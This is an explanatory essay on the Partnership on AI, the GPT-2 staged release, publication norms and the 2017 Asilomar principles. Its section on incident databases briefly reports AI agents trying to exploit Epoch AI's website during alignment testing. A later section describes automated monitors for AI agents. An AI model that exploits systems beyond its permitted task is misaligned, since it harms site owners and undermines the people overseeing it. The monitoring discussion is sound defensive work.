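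But the number of entries also depends on how much the editors read. They added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and Atherton (2026), the lead editor, writes that some came from working through older coverage. A leaderboard on the site credits him with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) criticises incident databases for relying on the media and volunteers, without a robust way to collect technical information. These databases are likely to miss a failure inside a company if it never reaches the press.

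The database covers the concerns of both fields. In 2020 a search for "policing" found 14 incidents. Incident 1828 concerns AI agents that tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, while another company was testing their alignment. Ethics and safety researchers can use the same list without agreeing on which cases matter more. The Partnership no longer runs the database, which now belongs to a separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative.

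### GPT-2 and staged release

Publication norms are shared expectations about when and how to release AI research that could be misused. A report that followed a 2017 workshop in Oxford had already proposed assessing risks before publication. The issue became much more pressing on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. It could write several plausible paragraphs on many subjects. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would hold back the full model because people might use it to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

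OpenAI instead published a small version and then larger ones, a procedure it called staged release. The February version had 124 million parameters, the values set during training. The May version had 355 million, the August version had 774 million, and the full model, released in November, had 1.5 billion. OpenAI spaced out the releases to give people time to study each version before a more capable one came out.

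Four outside research groups examined the larger models. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists bias, disinformation, use by extremists and the detection of machine-written text among their subjects. In a study by two Cornell researchers, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would.

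CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* recounts that many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity and making its work harder to check, while people in AI policy mostly approved. Some critics suggested the company rename itself "ClosedAI", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

Santa Clara University's *Open Source AI* notes that when OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay may have worked, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. The delay could not have lasted much longer, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. The delay had a clearer effect on other developers, as Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also held back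 their largest models.

### From a dinner to a white paper

The Partnership joined the discussion within weeks, hosting a dinner with OpenAI in early March 2019. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish breakthroughs such as a system that generates realistic video or one that finds weaknesses in software. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) later reported an informal survey of 20 AI researchers. Some favoured openness in almost all cases, some thought review before publication might be useful, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed, however, that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules.

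The Partnership on AI's project page listed three obstacles to publishing AI research cautiously. One company's caution achieves little if a competitor publishes the same result a month later. A researcher who withholds training data for safety reasons may have a paper rejected by a conference that requires open data. The third, more basic problem is that it is unclear whom to warn about a danger like realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight. Someone who discovers a software security flaw, by contrast, can warn the company that makes the software and give it time to prepare a fix.

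In May 2020 the Partnership and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute held two public consultations. The recommendations in the institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) included tools to help with publication decisions, extra pages in papers for discussing impact, and changes to peer review. The report also considered the danger that restrictions would constrain innovation or create a "black market" for AI research.

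NeurIPS ran a much larger experiment in 2020, when it required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, covering harms as well as benefits. The Partnership held a workshop at the conference called Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research. The requirement caused some confusion, partly because the US National Science Foundation uses "broader impacts" to mean the benefits of research. Some authors wrote only about benefits and others only about harms. For 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist that asks about "negative societal impacts" instead.

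These discussions contributed to *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, a white paper the Partnership on AI published on 6 May 2021. Rosie Campbell of the Partnership's staff led the project. The paper's recommendations cover accidents and unintended consequences as well as deliberate misuse.

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 1. Disclose additional information in papers |
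| | 2. Make discussion of downstream consequences a normal part of research |
| Research leaders | 3. Review possible consequences earlier in a project |
| | 4. Commend researchers who identify negative consequences |
| Conferences and journals | 5. Have peer reviewers assess how well authors engage with consequences |
| | 6. Set up a separate process to judge papers by their risks |

The first recommendation asks authors to include additional information on what their paper contributes and why, what might follow from it, and how much computing power the work used. Reporting the computing power helps others estimate who could afford to copy the work. Authors should concentrate on what their own paper adds, writing more if it adds more, and need not repeat every known danger of, say, facial recognition.

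The fifth and sixth recommendations divide the review of a paper's risks between two groups. Ordinary peer reviewers would judge only whether the authors had thought carefully about consequences, much as they judge whether authors know the earlier literature. A separate panel of experts from several disciplines would decide what to do about a dangerous paper. If the same reviewers did both jobs, authors would have a good reason to hide the worst risks.

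### An example: face-swapping video

Suppose a university team invents a way to put someone's face into a video using one photograph, when earlier methods needed hundreds. The team should explain that film studios might use it for special effects, and then ask what changes when one photograph is enough. Earlier methods mainly threatened people with many pictures online, such as actors and politicians, but the new one could also be used to make fake pornography of a private person with a single profile picture.

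The head of the laboratory should have raised this while the project was still an idea. The team could then have built a detector alongside the generator, or consulted people who help victims of image abuse. If the method runs on an ordinary home computer, the paper should make that clear, because almost anyone could then use it.

Peer reviewers at the conference would assess the depth and relevance of this discussion. The separate panel could accept the paper on condition that the team publish the detector and share the trained model only with researchers the team has vetted. The panel could also ask the team to remove technical details or delay publication.

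The example also shows where the advice is hard to follow. The sentence about profile pictures is useful to a reviewer, but also to an abuser looking for ideas. Vetting takes time that a small team may not have. And if another group has already posted similar code, keeping the model private may not protect anyone.

### Disagreements and risks

The Partnership on AI did not claim that the field agreed with it. Some researchers it consulted thought their job was to advance science, not to deal with the consequences of their work. Others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Even those who wanted to prevent harm disagreed, often strongly, about which measures would work and how much openness to give up.

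The white paper also contains a frank list of ways in which its own advice could go wrong:

- **Cost:** authors and overworked peer reviewers would have less time for other things.
- **Resentment:** slow or arbitrary reviews could turn researchers against the whole idea.
- **False security:** people might assume that a completed review had found every danger.
- **Perverse incentives:** authors might hide risks or play down their contribution, and companies might discuss minor problems to distract from their main business.
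- **Less free inquiry:** researchers might avoid basic work with no obvious benefit, and reviewers might reject harmless papers.
- **Subjectivity:** people from different cultures, or with different values, might disagree about which papers are too dangerous.

The perverse incentives seem the most serious problem, because the system depends on what authors choose to disclose. A separate panel can look for dangers the authors left out, but this is only a partial solution because the authors usually know the work best.

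### A topic for both communities

Publication norms were a much better subject for joint work than SafeLife. A researcher worried about surveillance and one worried about highly capable future systems can both ask what to release, when and to whom, without first agreeing on which danger is worse. The Partnership received feedback on the white paper from both communities. The ethics researchers included Raji, Hanna Wallach and Solon Barocas, who had helped to organise the first fairness workshop in 2014. The safety researchers included Stuart Russell of the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their names don't show how much the two groups talked to each other.

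Agreement was easier because the recommendations concern procedure. In June 2020 a large group of researchers wrote to the publisher Springer about a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces, and called on all publishers to refuse such studies. The Partnership used the episode to show that careless publishing can damage a reputation, but took no position on the demand. Whether some research should be published at all is the kind of question that had divided the fairness group over Google's competition.

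Most of the white paper's examples are also of present harms, such as biased datasets, abusive chatbots and facial recognition. It has less on the systems that most worry safety researchers. It comes closest in a list of features that might justify extra scrutiny, which includes a radically new design and a technique that makes an activity vastly easier to do on a large scale.

### Uptake

The clearest use of the Partnership's guidelines by a large company came in May 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Meta cited the guidelines when it published its development notes, which included a training logbook and details of the computing power used. Researchers had to apply for access to the full model. Publishing the notes fits the recommendation on disclosure well, but Meta might have published them anyway because it also wanted other researchers to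 build on its work.

The Partnership's influence on conferences is harder to establish. NeurIPS announced its checklist in March 2021, before the white paper came out, and the Partnership welcomed it as a step in the right direction. The conference still used a checklist in 2025, with questions about harmful impacts and about safeguards for models at high risk of misuse. The conference's own experience in 2020 may have shaped these checklists more than the Partnership did.

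Leading laboratories have moved further from openness than OpenAI did in 2019. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer access to their strongest models as a service without publishing the trained models. This allows them to monitor users and block some misuse, but it also protects a valuable product. The Partnership warned in 2021 that outsiders struggle to distinguish caution from the protection of trade secrets. It suggested that authors disclose their funding and any changes their employer made to a paper, but this does not help when a company publishes no paper.

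## Who left the Partnership on AI and what it works on now

The Partnership's advice on publication, like most of its output, relied on companies changing their practices voluntarily. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020, partly because it had seen no sign that companies were making such changes.

### Access Now's resignation

When Access Now joined about a year earlier, it wrote that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. It planned to use its membership to press for enforcement and accountability.

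In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. The membership figures don't show this, as VentureBeat (2020) counted more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups. But a group can be a member without having much say. For example, staff and research fellows, not members, had written that year's paper against PATTERN.

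Access Now also did not find that the Partnership had changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. A year is a short time to judge, and a rights group sees little of what happens inside Amazon or Microsoft. Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied through VentureBeat that it had only two years of programme work behind it and that changing industry practice takes longer. She gave one public example, that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI). She also said the fairness work had influenced how companies handled fairness internally, but declined to name them. This was a weak answer, because outsiders cannot check a claim about unnamed companies.

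Access Now's last complaint was that the members' views differed too much for the Partnership's output to be of much use to it. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and "red lines", including an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. In its paper on facial recognition, the Partnership took no position on whether anyone should use the technology, and Access Now did not expect that to change.

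### Should a body like this support bans?

Lyons said the Partnership decides case by case where it can have the most impact, and that it is not always in the best position to take a stance. On its *About Us* page, the Partnership describes itself as neither a trade group nor an advocacy organisation.

There is a reasonable case for the Partnership's neutrality on banning facial recognition. The campaign for a ban did not need another supporter, because the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members at the time, had already led or supported bans in cities, state legislatures and Congress. Amazon and Microsoft, also members, sold the technology. If the Partnership had called for a ban, it might well have lost the vendors and become another coalition of people who already agreed. Staying neutral kept the campaigners in contact with the companies they wanted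 to influence.

But the Partnership did take sides on some issues. It had opposed jailing people on the basis of risk scores and using PATTERN for early transfers, but no member company sold COMPAS or PATTERN. A body that criticises outsiders' products but not its funders' favours the funders in practice, even if it has good reasons for each decision. Amazon and Microsoft suspended facial recognition sales to the police in June 2020, but the huge street protests at the time are a likelier cause than anything the Partnership had published.

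Leaving therefore made sense for Access Now, whose priority was a ban. Its departure is weaker evidence about whether the Partnership was useful to members with more modest aims.

### Baidu's departure

Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined in 2018 and left in 2020. According to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, a summary of a *Wired* report, the company cited high membership fees and its own financial difficulties. *Wired* estimated that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars. A fee of $300,000 would have been about 0.002 percent of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. Experts thought that rising tension between the United States and China was the more important cause.

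Baidu's departure left the Partnership without a Chinese company, though it had nothing to do with the division between AI ethics and AI safety. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, has joined since, but no large Chinese developer has.

### Members, money and leadership

Three better-known rights groups, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, have also left. They were members in October 2020 but are not on the partner list in the Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The list gives no reasons for their absence.

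Most of the ethics groups stayed. Of the 18 ethics and rights groups that had joined by October 2017, 14 are still on the list, including the ACLU, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society. The fourth group no longer listed, Doteveryone, closed in 2020. Three of the four safety groups remain, and the other, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024.

The partner list has about 140 names. Additions since 2017 include the Korea AI Safety Institute on the safety side, the Ada Lovelace Institute on the ethics side, and Mastercard, JPMorganChase and IKEA, which belong to neither. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft are partners, but Anthropic is not. The total had passed 150 by July 2026, according to the Partnership on AI (2026).

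Companies supplied 53 percent of the Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025, and philanthropy supplied the other 47 percent. Jerremy Holland, director of AI research at Apple, chaired the board that year, according to the organization's *Annual Report 2025*. The two directors who joined in 2025 were Helen King of Google DeepMind and Christina Colclough of the Why Not Lab, so the old balance between company and outside seats still seems to guide appointments.

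Rebecca Finlay became chief executive in 2021. That March, Finlay (2021), in *PAI Begins Strategic 5-Year Review and Requests Partner Input*, asked members where the Partnership could have the most impact over the next five years. The Partnership on AI's *Our Process* lists the resulting criteria for choosing topics. A subject for a meeting should be a "sociotechnical challenge", one that involves people and institutions as well as the technology. A longer project should also offer room for action with members and have their commitment, for example through funding or engagement. A project that no company wants to fund or engage with therefore starts at a disadvantage, though the criteria don't give any company a veto.

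### Synthetic media

The clearest success under Finlay is a framework on synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered. It grew out of the deepfake work that Lyons had mentioned. The Partnership launched it in 2023 with ten supporters. The Partnership's *AI & Human Connection* puts the number of adopters at 18, including TikTok and the dating company Bumble. The advice covers organisations that build the tools, people who create media with them and platforms that distribute the results.

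Supporters also write case studies of how they applied the framework. Sixteen organisations had done so by 2024, among them OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the BBC, and a final round in 2025 included Google and two civil society groups. This is a much better answer to Access Now than Lyons could give in 2020, because the companies are named and readers can examine what they report. But the companies still write the accounts themselves, and they are unlikely to volunteer cases that make them look bad.

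In 2021 the Partnership published recommendations on the treatment of data enrichment workers, the people who label and check training data. According to its anniversary timeline, Google DeepMind adopted the recommendations in 2022.

### The 2023 guidance on foundation models

In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Partnership released *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023). A foundation model is a general model, such as the ones behind chatbots, that other developers can build on. The guidance contains 22 guidelines, and how many apply depends on the model's capabilities and how the developer releases it.

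The developer first chooses one of three model types on the website of the Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*.

| Model type | Typical features | Examples given |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized narrow purpose | A narrow, well-defined task and a lower risk of misuse | Music generators |
| Advanced narrow and general purpose | Realistic synthetic content, use in many contexts, or potential for serious misuse | GPT-4, ChatGPT, voice impersonation, code generation |
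| Paradigm-shifting or frontier | Far greater ability or computing power than existing models, signs of self-learning, or direct action in the real world | Extremely large models that handle several kinds of data |

A model does not need every feature to belong to a type, and a developer who is unsure should choose the more capable one. The next choice is the type of release:

- **Open access:** people outside the company can obtain the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.
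- **Restricted access:** people can use the model through a controlled service but cannot possess it.
- **Closed development:** only staff and a few outside testers have access.
- **Research release:** the developer shares a model of limited usefulness to demonstrate an idea.

The website then lists the relevant guidelines, with a minimum ("baseline") practice for most of them and more demanding recommendations. For example, ten guidelines apply to a company that wants to publish the weights of a music generator. At a minimum, the company should test the model for fairness and foreseeable misuse, publish key details such as its architecture and the computing power used, and pay data workers above the local living wage. Monitoring the model after release is only a recommendation.

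All 22 guidelines apply to a company that offers a frontier model through a controlled service. The company should also let outsiders evaluate the model, report incidents, plan how to retire the model and examine its effects on human rights. If the company later makes a major update to the model, it should go through the guidance again.

Restricted release has the longest list of guidelines, even though open release is harder to control. This is because the Partnership advises developers to restrict frontier models until they have demonstrated adequate safeguards. Some guidelines also make little sense for an open model, since a company that shuts down its own service cannot retire the copies other people have downloaded.

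The frontier category quickly became dated. One of its tests is whether the developer lets the model carry out commands or take actions in the real world, which was unusual in 2023 but is now standard in commercial products. In November 2024 the Partnership added separate checklists for three situations. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) lists these as restricted frontier models, frontier models inside a company's own products, and open general-purpose models. The checklist for open general-purpose models relies partly on the organisations that adapt and distribute a model to keep it safe, because its original developer no longer controls it.

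The 2023 guidance uses "safety" very broadly. One chart names 16 risks, including bias, hate speech, surveillance, environmental damage and poor treatment of data workers. Automated cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons come closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. The chart, which the Partnership warns is incomplete, omits loss of human control and systems that pursue the wrong objective, like the boat in the lagoon. Seven of the 22 guidelines come under the heading of societal impact. Despite the document's title, an ethics researcher would probably find more familiar material in it than a safety researcher.

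### Detecting failures in AI agents

The work on agents is closer to AI safety. Agents are systems that take actions, such as sending messages or making payments, rather than only producing text as a chatbot does. The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from September 2025, recommends automated monitors that track an agent while it works and stop it or alert a person when they detect something unusual.

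How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, whether they are reversible, and its "affordances", meaning what its design enables it to do. An agent that drafts a résumé needs little because the user can correct the draft, while one that pays suppliers needs much more because it handles financial data and transfers are hard to undo. The risk rises further if that agent can choose its own tools and remember earlier sessions, because an early mistake can spread through many later steps. The report therefore recommends checks before an action, during it and across the whole task.

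Monitoring an agent may cost about as much as running it, which is already expensive. A monitor also has to raise enough alarms to catch the failures that matter without overwhelming the people who have to respond.

The 13 authors came from the Partnership's staff, OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities, two security think tanks and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. The seed money came from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to the Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change*, which also announced a new steering committee on AI safety. Srikumar, the first author, argued in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that developers should build monitoring before a public failure forces them to. She is a personal link to the safety community, since she leads the Partnership's safety programme and advises Cambridge's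 Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to the Partnership's summary, a later report found that the software frameworks for building agents do not consistently produce the records businesses need to monitor those agents.

### The plan for 2027 to 2031

The Partnership adopted a new strategic plan in 2026. According to the published summary, it will focus for the next five years on trust in the "AI value chain", roughly the series of organisations that build, adapt and use a system, with particular attention to human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. The summary does not mention fairness or catastrophic risk, although both could fit under trust.

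One of the Partnership's current projects is guidance on how chatbots should respond to people who are suicidal or harming themselves. The Partnership held a workshop in March 2026 with AI companies, clinicians, researchers, civil society groups and people with lived experience. It plans to release a first version of the guidance in late 2026 and a final one in 2027.

The Partnership is also building a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will report what they have done to make AI more responsible. The public should get access in spring 2027. A separate annual report will assess whether those actions had results. Together they address Access Now's complaint about the lack of visible change, but how well they do so depends largely on whether the annual report names any member that has achieved nothing.

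### Which community the agenda serves

The Partnership's current agenda mostly serves organisations that build, buy or regulate AI. When it draws on either research community, that community is more often ethics than safety. The 2025 annual report highlights 12 reports, guides and sets of case studies, which fall roughly into the following groups.

| Closest subject | Publications in 2025 |
|---|---|
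| AI safety (1) | Failure detection in agents |
| AI ethics (3) | Inclusive AI; demographic data; workers' role in AI transparency |
| Synthetic media (2) | The last case studies; lessons from all the case studies |
| Governance and business practice (6) | Global governance of agents; preparing for agent governance; documenting foundation models; a toolkit on rules and standards; corporate disclosure; AI in enterprises |

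The argument that the Partnership has drifted toward safety rests largely on its vocabulary and on recent public statements. It announced its policy committee under the title *The AI Community Must Align on Safety*. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, from September 2026, Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Finlay (2026) called for new systems to be independently tested against agreed thresholds before release, for safety protocols to be published and for incidents to be reported. Many safety researchers want the same things. But Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also wanted a common baseline grounded in human rights law, and they drew on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as well as the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. Apart from the agent work, the Partnership has produced little since SafeLife that a technical safety researcher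 would use.

The Partnership on AI still covers ethics, but it has moved away from the kind of ethics work it became known for in 2019. Its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) describes a forum it held in Geneva in July 2026, where speakers discussed human rights, workers' influence over AI and the exclusion of poorer countries. One example was call centres, where AI assistance had raised productivity by 14 to 15 percent but wages had not kept pace. The Partnership's website also carried an article that June on AI bias against LGBTQIA+ people. However, what looks like an older version of the site's menu lists a programme on inclusive research and design that is missing from the current menu, while AI safety still has its own entry. In its main products, the Partnership now advises companies on how to use a technology well and seldom tells a government to stop using one.

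That change is the best evidence for general industry practice. The Partnership now has a committee for companies that use AI, and its recent publications advise them on how to adopt AI and what to disclose to investors. Its 2025 forum met at Salesforce Tower in San Francisco. The Partnership's *Building Trust and Defining the Future at PAI’s 2025 Partner Forum* (2025) opens with the finding that 95 percent of companies investing in AI pilots saw no return, and argues that AI will succeed only if people trust it. An executive can accept that argument without having a view on the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety.

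## The Asilomar conference of 2017 and its 23 principles

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute hosted about 160 people at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to discuss how to keep AI beneficial. They agreed on 23 principles. The guests included three of the five researchers who had announced the Partnership on AI, whose board first met a few weeks later. The conference left no staff, budget or working groups, so its influence depended on the principles and on the people who met there.

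### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute held an earlier conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes a meeting of leading AI developers with economists, lawyers and ethicists. The hosts admitted no journalists, and nobody could pass on a speaker's remarks without permission. The sessions covered jobs, law and ethics, the prospects for human-level AI, and the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve themselves faster and faster.

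The meeting produced an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial, which more than 8,000 people signed. Elon Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for a research programme, according to its *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). That was nearly six times what the Oxford and Berkeley institutes had spent on AI safety in 2014.

The Asilomar meeting began with a two-day workshop for the institute's grant recipients. They presented work on how machines might learn human values, how to prove that software behaves as intended, and how to keep it under control. They also covered governance and education. The main conference followed from 6 to 8 January, according to *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017). Attendance was by invitation, and the institute published talks only with the speaker's approval. The sponsors were Musk, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas,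 Open Philanthropy and a university research centre.

### Who came and who spoke

Conn's list of attendees has 156 names and omits at least two speakers. AI safety was very well represented. Stuart Russell, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom all spoke during the week, as did four people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. All three founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gave talks or joined panels (CSER, 2017).

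A smaller group came from AI ethics. It included Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who had chaired the AI Now symposium in New York six months earlier. The group also included the law scholar Ryan Calo, Anthony Romero of the ACLU, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, and the ethicists Patrick Lin and Wendell Wallach.

Most of the people who measured bias in software did not attend. The attendee list does not include Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas, who had organised the first fairness workshop in 2014, or Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist who helped to define fairness mathematically. Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, who soon afterwards tested commercial face-analysis software for racial and gender bias, are also absent from it. Attendees heard about ethics mainly from lawyers, campaigners and philosophers.

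The timetable also gave more time to long-term questions. The main conference had five three-hour sessions. The first reviewed progress since Puerto Rico, and the second covered the economy. Human-level AI and superintelligence took up all of Saturday apart from the small-group discussions. Law, policy and ethics shared the final session on Sunday morning, when Crawford, Calo and Romero sat on panels. Whittaker does not appear in the published programme.

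On Saturday afternoon, a panel of nine that included no ethics researchers was asked whether superintelligence was possible. Everyone said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said no and got a laugh (Metz, 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*).

### How the organisers drafted the list

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the drafting, which started well before anyone reached California:

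1. The organisers reviewed earlier reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology.
2. They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of draft principles.
3. They surveyed the people who were coming, who suggested improvements and additional principles, and then revised the draft heavily.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft. They improved some principles, added several, and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same one.
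5. A final survey asked all the participants how far they supported each version. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90 percent supported it.

Lin liked this method. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he compares the result to a meta-analysis, because it consolidated lists that Stanford, the engineering association IEEE and the White House had already produced. Gizmodo reported that the discussions were often contentious.

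The 90% approval threshold matters more than any other part of the process. If 150 people answer the final survey, a text needs 135 supporters, so any 16 people can keep it out. Suppose a small group has written two versions of a principle on accountability. 120 people support the strong version, which obliges companies to let independent experts inspect any system that has harmed someone, while 142 support a weaker one, which says only that it should be possible to find out why a system caused harm. The weak version goes on the list, even though four-fifths of the participants would have accepted the strong one. The numbers and the strong version are invented, but the weak version is very close to the real Failure Transparency principle.

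A 90 percent rule therefore favours principles that require little of anyone. It also lets a minority block a principle only if the minority exceeds 10 percent. In a group of 150, twelve ethics researchers who considered a principle on superintelligence a distraction could not have blocked it, since the other 138 people would make up 92 percent, while thirty safety researchers could have blocked any principle.

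Each of the 23 principles could have received 90 percent support even if no participant supported the whole list. If 15 of the 150 people objected to each principle, there would be 345 objections, enough for every participant to have disliked two principles.

### What the principles cover

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) groups its 23 principles under three headings. The table also sorts them by whether they mainly concern present harms, advanced future systems, or both. Some placements are debatable because many of the principles are very general.

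| Heading | Mainly present harms | Mainly advanced AI | Both or general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Issues (5) | | | Research Goal; Research Funding; Science-Policy Link; Research Culture; Race Avoidance |
| Ethics and Values (13) | Failure Transparency; Judicial Transparency; Personal Privacy; Liberty and Privacy; AI Arms Race | Value Alignment; Non-subversion | Safety; Responsibility; Human Values; Shared Benefit; Shared Prosperity; Human Control |
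| Longer-term Issues (5) | | Capability Caution; Importance; Risks; Recursive Self-Improvement; Common Good | |

Five of the 23 principles concern present harms, seven concern advanced AI, and eleven could apply to either. The AI Arms Race principle is in the first group because it concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which armies were already developing. The Value Alignment principle, which is about making an AI system's goals and behaviour accord with human values, applies to "highly autonomous" systems.

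The principles seem reasonably balanced between the two communities, except that they barely address the main subject of fairness research. The words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear, and "fair" appears only once, in a question about how to update legal systems. The nearest substitute is the Human Values principle, under which AI should be compatible with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. ProPublica had published its investigation of COMPAS, the courtroom risk score, only eight months before the conference.

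The 90 percent rule is a poor explanation for the gap, because few people at Asilomar would have voted against a sentence condemning racial discrimination by software. More likely, nobody pressed hard for one, or the organisers thought general language about rights was enough. Either would have been less likely if Hardt or Gebru had been there.

GeekWire connected the Judicial Transparency principle with the controversy over biased sentencing software. The principle requires that any autonomous system involved in a judicial decision provide a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit. The secrecy of COMPAS would conflict with this requirement, at least if a program that only advises a judge qualifies as an autonomous system. But a vendor could comply by fully explaining its calculation to a court's expert, while leaving the unequal error rates unchanged.

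Others also found the wording too narrow. Bill Hibbard, who had been at the Puerto Rico meeting, objected that Failure Transparency applies only to harm and Judicial Transparency only to courts. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he warned that much of what advanced systems do would be too subtle for people to notice. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, point out that Personal Privacy gives people rights over the data they generate but not over data that others collect about them. For example, a tenant could control her own search history but not a landlord's file on her.

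### Agreement on Capability Caution

The signatures concealed some hesitation. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Future of Life Institute in its *Dan Weld Interview* that he had been "a little bit torn" about signing.

Weld's main example was Capability Caution, which reads in part, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". He agreed with the sentence, since a scientist should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, an idea he considered a distraction from bigger and nearer problems. He worried much more about job losses or terrorists misusing AI than about a machine deciding to attack people on its own.

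Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, signed the same sentence for almost the opposite reason. He compared AI safety to cryptography, where designers assume the worst case. Without a consensus, he thought, researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Both signatures under Capability Caution therefore give no guidance on whether the next research grant should go to work on unemployment or on superintelligence.

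Weld also found it hard to disagree with the Risks principle, which says that planning for catastrophic or existential risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact", but he did not think existential risk deserved much time. Lin saw a problem in the word "commensurate". Expected impact usually means probability multiplied by damage, so a very unlikely event can have a large expected impact if the damage would be enormous. A 0.000001 percent chance of killing 7.5 billion people means 75 expected deaths. Also counting a trillion people who might otherwise live in the future raises the figure to more than 10,000, even though the danger will almost certainly never occur. So two people can endorse the principle and still disagree completely about how much to spend.

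The Asilomar principles were not ranked, so they could not settle the main dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, which is about priorities. Weld similarly complained that the list did not show which principles mattered most. He also wanted more discussion at the conference of nearer risks, especially of how to make machine learning systems explainable. He contrasted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which could not hurt anyone, with a much less intelligent trading system at Knight Capital that lost $440 million in 45 minutes. He thought the immediate danger depended more on what a system could do without supervision than on how intelligent it was.

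Weld's position was arguably closer to both communities than he suggested. Explanations would help a patient see why a program recommended a treatment and help a safety researcher check whether a robot has interpreted its user's wishes correctly. The conference could have built a research agenda on that overlap, but the principles mention explanation only for cases of harm and court decisions.

### Signatures and the California resolution

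More than 800 people had signed the principles when GeekWire wrote about them in January 2017, and more than 1,500 had signed by the end of the month. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) put the total above 3,800. The institute's counter later showed 5,720, so about two-thirds of the signatures came in the first 20 months. The signatories are an impressively varied group that includes Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yoshua Bengio, Jeff Dean of Google and Romero of the ACLU. Signing did not commit them to any specific action.

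California's legislature endorsed the principles in a 2018 resolution. According to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), the resolution passed the Assembly on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August. The Senate vote was unanimous. The resolution, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), supports the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related policy but does not require any company or agency to act. In the same session, the legislature passed Senate Bill 10, the law on pretrial risk scores. Lawmakers could support both because the Judicial Transparency principle does not settle whether a court should use such a score.

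An Assembly member tried to renew the endorsement in 2023. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the new resolution "virtually identical" to the earlier one and said the principles were as relevant as ever, even though six years were several lifetimes in technology. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to none, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023), but it died in a Senate committee, according to the California Legislature's record, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023).

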